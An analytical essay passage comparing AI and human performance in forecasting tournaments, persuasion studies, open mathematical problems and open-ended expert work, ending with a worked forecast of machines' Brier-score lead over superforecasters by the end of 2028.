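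The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average lead of a team of ten professionals over a team of the ten best bots:

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
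| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The latest lead is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four individual professionals still beat every individual bot. But de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate public tournament on Metaculus in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

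The comparison also depends on which systems are tested. A chart in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* showed models still well below the professionals in May 2026, but it included only general-purpose models as sold. The stronger entries wrap such models in software that searches for news, divides a question into parts and combines several forecasts.

The 2025 prediction allowed for parity, so it still holds, but only just. If machines stop improving now, that will be good evidence of a low ceiling. The small change between the last two Metaculus seasons is consistent with a ceiling, but two seasons are too few to tell, and the uncertainty in each is larger than the change between them.

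On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone improved on that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, and of those with enough results to judge, 442 had done worse than the price. Nobody had beaten it by a statistically significant amount after correcting for the number of tests. The closest were one of Cassi's systems and the superforecaster median.

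This may mean that market prices are close to the best obtainable forecasts, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Or the test may be too weak to detect a small advantage, since an entrant needs very strong evidence to stand out among 527. Either way, a system can look nearly as good as a superforecaster on these questions by copying the price, so matching superforecasters here is weaker evidence of judgment than matching them on questions without a price.

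### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test because it concerns people acting against their own interests. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises an earlier set of controlled trials for this reason. In some, participants talked to an AI system and then only said whether they believed a claim, so they had nothing to lose. In others, the AI tried to persuade them to give a £20 bonus to charity. Many people give to charity anyway, so success at this is weak evidence that AI could talk someone into something dangerous. The researchers who ran the trials acknowledged that the setting was unrealistic.

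*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, "soon" is defensible, but "already" overstates results that show only parity. In a fair test of persuasion, trained people and machines would make the same request, with the same time and information, to listeners who stood to lose something they valued.

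The result would also depend heavily on the unit of measurement. Suppose a person and a machine each persuade one listener in a hundred, but the person has 20 conversations a day and the machine has 20,000. They do equally well per conversation, but the machine persuades 200 people a day while the person persuades one every five days. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed part of this difficulty when they said it was unclear how much the prediction should allow for humans' limited patience.

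### Mathematics and open-ended work

By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, put more weight on the distinction between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on the two. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society.

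Mathematics is the clearest case of a task with checkable answers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's internal models. The previous record for one year was four, and the total for 1992 to 2025 was less than 32.

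OpenAI's release of October 2026 gives some idea of how much room machines have left to improve. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of those, or about 234, and proved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, which shows that a machine can be far ahead of people and still fail most of the time. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000.

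Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results in the previous decade. The machines' lead therefore does not come mainly from searching through cases quickly.

These results show that there was a lot of room to improve on human mathematicians. Anyone estimating this in 2024 from the slow progress on famous problems would have struggled to tell nearly impossible problems from those that were just too hard for people. The same confusion is possible with forecasting now.

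A count of solved problems measures the machines' lead today, but a forecast of economic effects needs a measure more closely tied to those effects. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic calculation in signal processing, by so little that Aaronson does not expect anyone to adopt it soon. He does think the ideas would eventually have practical value if people understood them.

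Machines do much worse on work that only an expert can judge. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant background and use tools, as the staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models averaged 65% of the marks in October. A month later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

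Other tests of open-ended work have had similar results. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's share rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5.

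One likely reason for the difference is that a program can check a proof. A system can therefore make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. To learn from research plans in the same way, it would need to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

The weaker results show that machines have not yet reached the human level in open-ended work. They do not show that there is little room for machines to exceed people, because neither Epoch's test nor the Remote Labor Index can measure much beyond the human level. A model that met the employee standard on every task would get full marks whether it was slightly better than the staff or a hundred times better.

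### Measuring machines in multiples of the human band

Some forecasts measure machine ability against the differences among people. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, defines levels of superhuman research ability by multiples of the gap between the median researcher and the best one. At least in theory, this avoids having to find a maximum or a unit for research ability.

Chess shows how much such a definition depends on the median. The table uses the working figure of 800 points for Stockfish's lead over Carlsen and the central estimate of 918 points for Carlsen's distance from perfect play.

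| Player taken as the median | Rating | Gap to Carlsen | Stockfish's lead, as a multiple of the gap | Perfect play's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who has just learned the rules | 200 | 2,682 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Median active tournament player | 1,650 | 1,232 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Grandmaster | 2,500 | 382 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Suppose a machine counts as superhuman only if it leads the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median player. Stockfish qualifies if the median player is a grandmaster. If the median player is an ordinary tournament player, a machine would need a rating of about 5,350. That is well above any plausible estimate for perfect play, so no machine could qualify.

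Go gives a similar result. A top professional is about eight stones stronger than a 1-dan amateur. Perfect play is probably only two to three and a half stones stronger than the professional, so no machine could be 16 stones stronger than the professional.

Researchers at a leading AI company are a highly selected group, so the grandmaster row is the closer comparison. Stockfish's lead over chess players is probably twice the gap within such a group, which suggests that a lead of that size is possible. Even this is uncertain, because Stockfish's lead could plausibly be anywhere from 450 to 1,100 points, or 1.2 to 2.9 times the gap. The game data cannot show that research has as much headroom, or how soon a machine might use it up.

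The choice of unit causes a larger problem in research than in chess, because researchers have no rating system that everyone accepts. Suppose the best researcher produces ten times as much as the median one, and a machine exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between those two people. If the gap is a difference in output, it is nine times the median output, and the machine produces 10 + 2 × 9 = 28 times the median output. If the gap is a ratio, the machine produces 10 × 10² = 1,000 times the median output. The machine could then be either 2.8 or 100 times as productive as the best researcher. Any forecast that uses the gap between the median and best human as its unit should therefore state who the median person is and whether the gap is a difference or a ratio.

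### A forecast for the end of 2028

Forecasting itself is a good task to apply the procedure to, because it has a scoring rule, a human standard and several years of results. The task is to estimate probabilities for questions like those on ForecastBench. The human standard is the superforecaster median, without AI assistance, and the machine is the best system entered. The aim is to predict the machine's lead, in Brier points, at the end of 2028.

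Chance affects many of the events, so no forecaster could achieve a perfect score of 0, and the superforecasters' score of 0.081 could improve by less than 0.081. No one has beaten market prices, which suggests that the possible improvement is small on market questions, but 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on other questions, which suggests some room there. An overall improvement of 0.02 seems a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 0.01 to 0.04. At 0.02, the superforecasters' probabilities would typically be about 14 percentage points from the best obtainable ones, since 0.14² is about 0.02.

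A straight line at 0.015 a year would give machines a lead of about 0.037 by the end of 2028, two and a half years after parity. That is more than the central estimate of the headroom, so the line can't continue. A better assumption is that each year removes a constant fraction of the machines' avoidable error. If H is the headroom and q is the fraction of avoidable error that remains after a year, the lead t years after parity is

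H × (1 − q^t)

The machines' gap to superforecasters fell from 0.032 to 0.017 in the year to October 2025. Adding the headroom, H, to the gap gives the machines' distance from the ceiling, so q was (0.017 + H) / (0.032 + H), or 0.71 for a headroom of 0.02. If the July results are right, progress then sped up, because the remaining 0.017 disappeared in nine months. The table gives the lead at each pace.

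| Headroom | Lead at the pace of 2024–25 | Lead at the pace of October 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 0.04 | 0.018 | 0.028 |

The old human baseline may make machines look better than they are, and progress might stall. A fair forecast is therefore a lead of about 0.01, with a range from zero to 0.03. The limits of this range are judgments, like those for the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish.

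For a single decision, 0.01 is hardly noticeable. It is the average cost of saying 60% when the best obtainable probability is 50%. Over many questions it adds up. Suppose that the difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1, an invented but plausible figure:

| Questions in the contest | Chance that the machine wins |
|---|---|
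| 50 | 76% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

A government that asks for one forecast about one election would gain very little from such a machine, but a trader who makes a thousand bets a year could gain a great deal until other traders used the same system. Narayanan and Kapoor set no threshold for "meaningfully" outperforming people, so it is unclear whether a lead of 0.01 would refute them.

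Live contests will narrow the range of headroom estimates sooner than more theory about the ceiling will. If a machine leads current superforecasters by more than 0.01 on the same questions, and the lead is too large to be luck, the lowest estimate is too low. If machines still only match superforecasters at the end of 2027 despite much better models, the headroom is probably close to zero.
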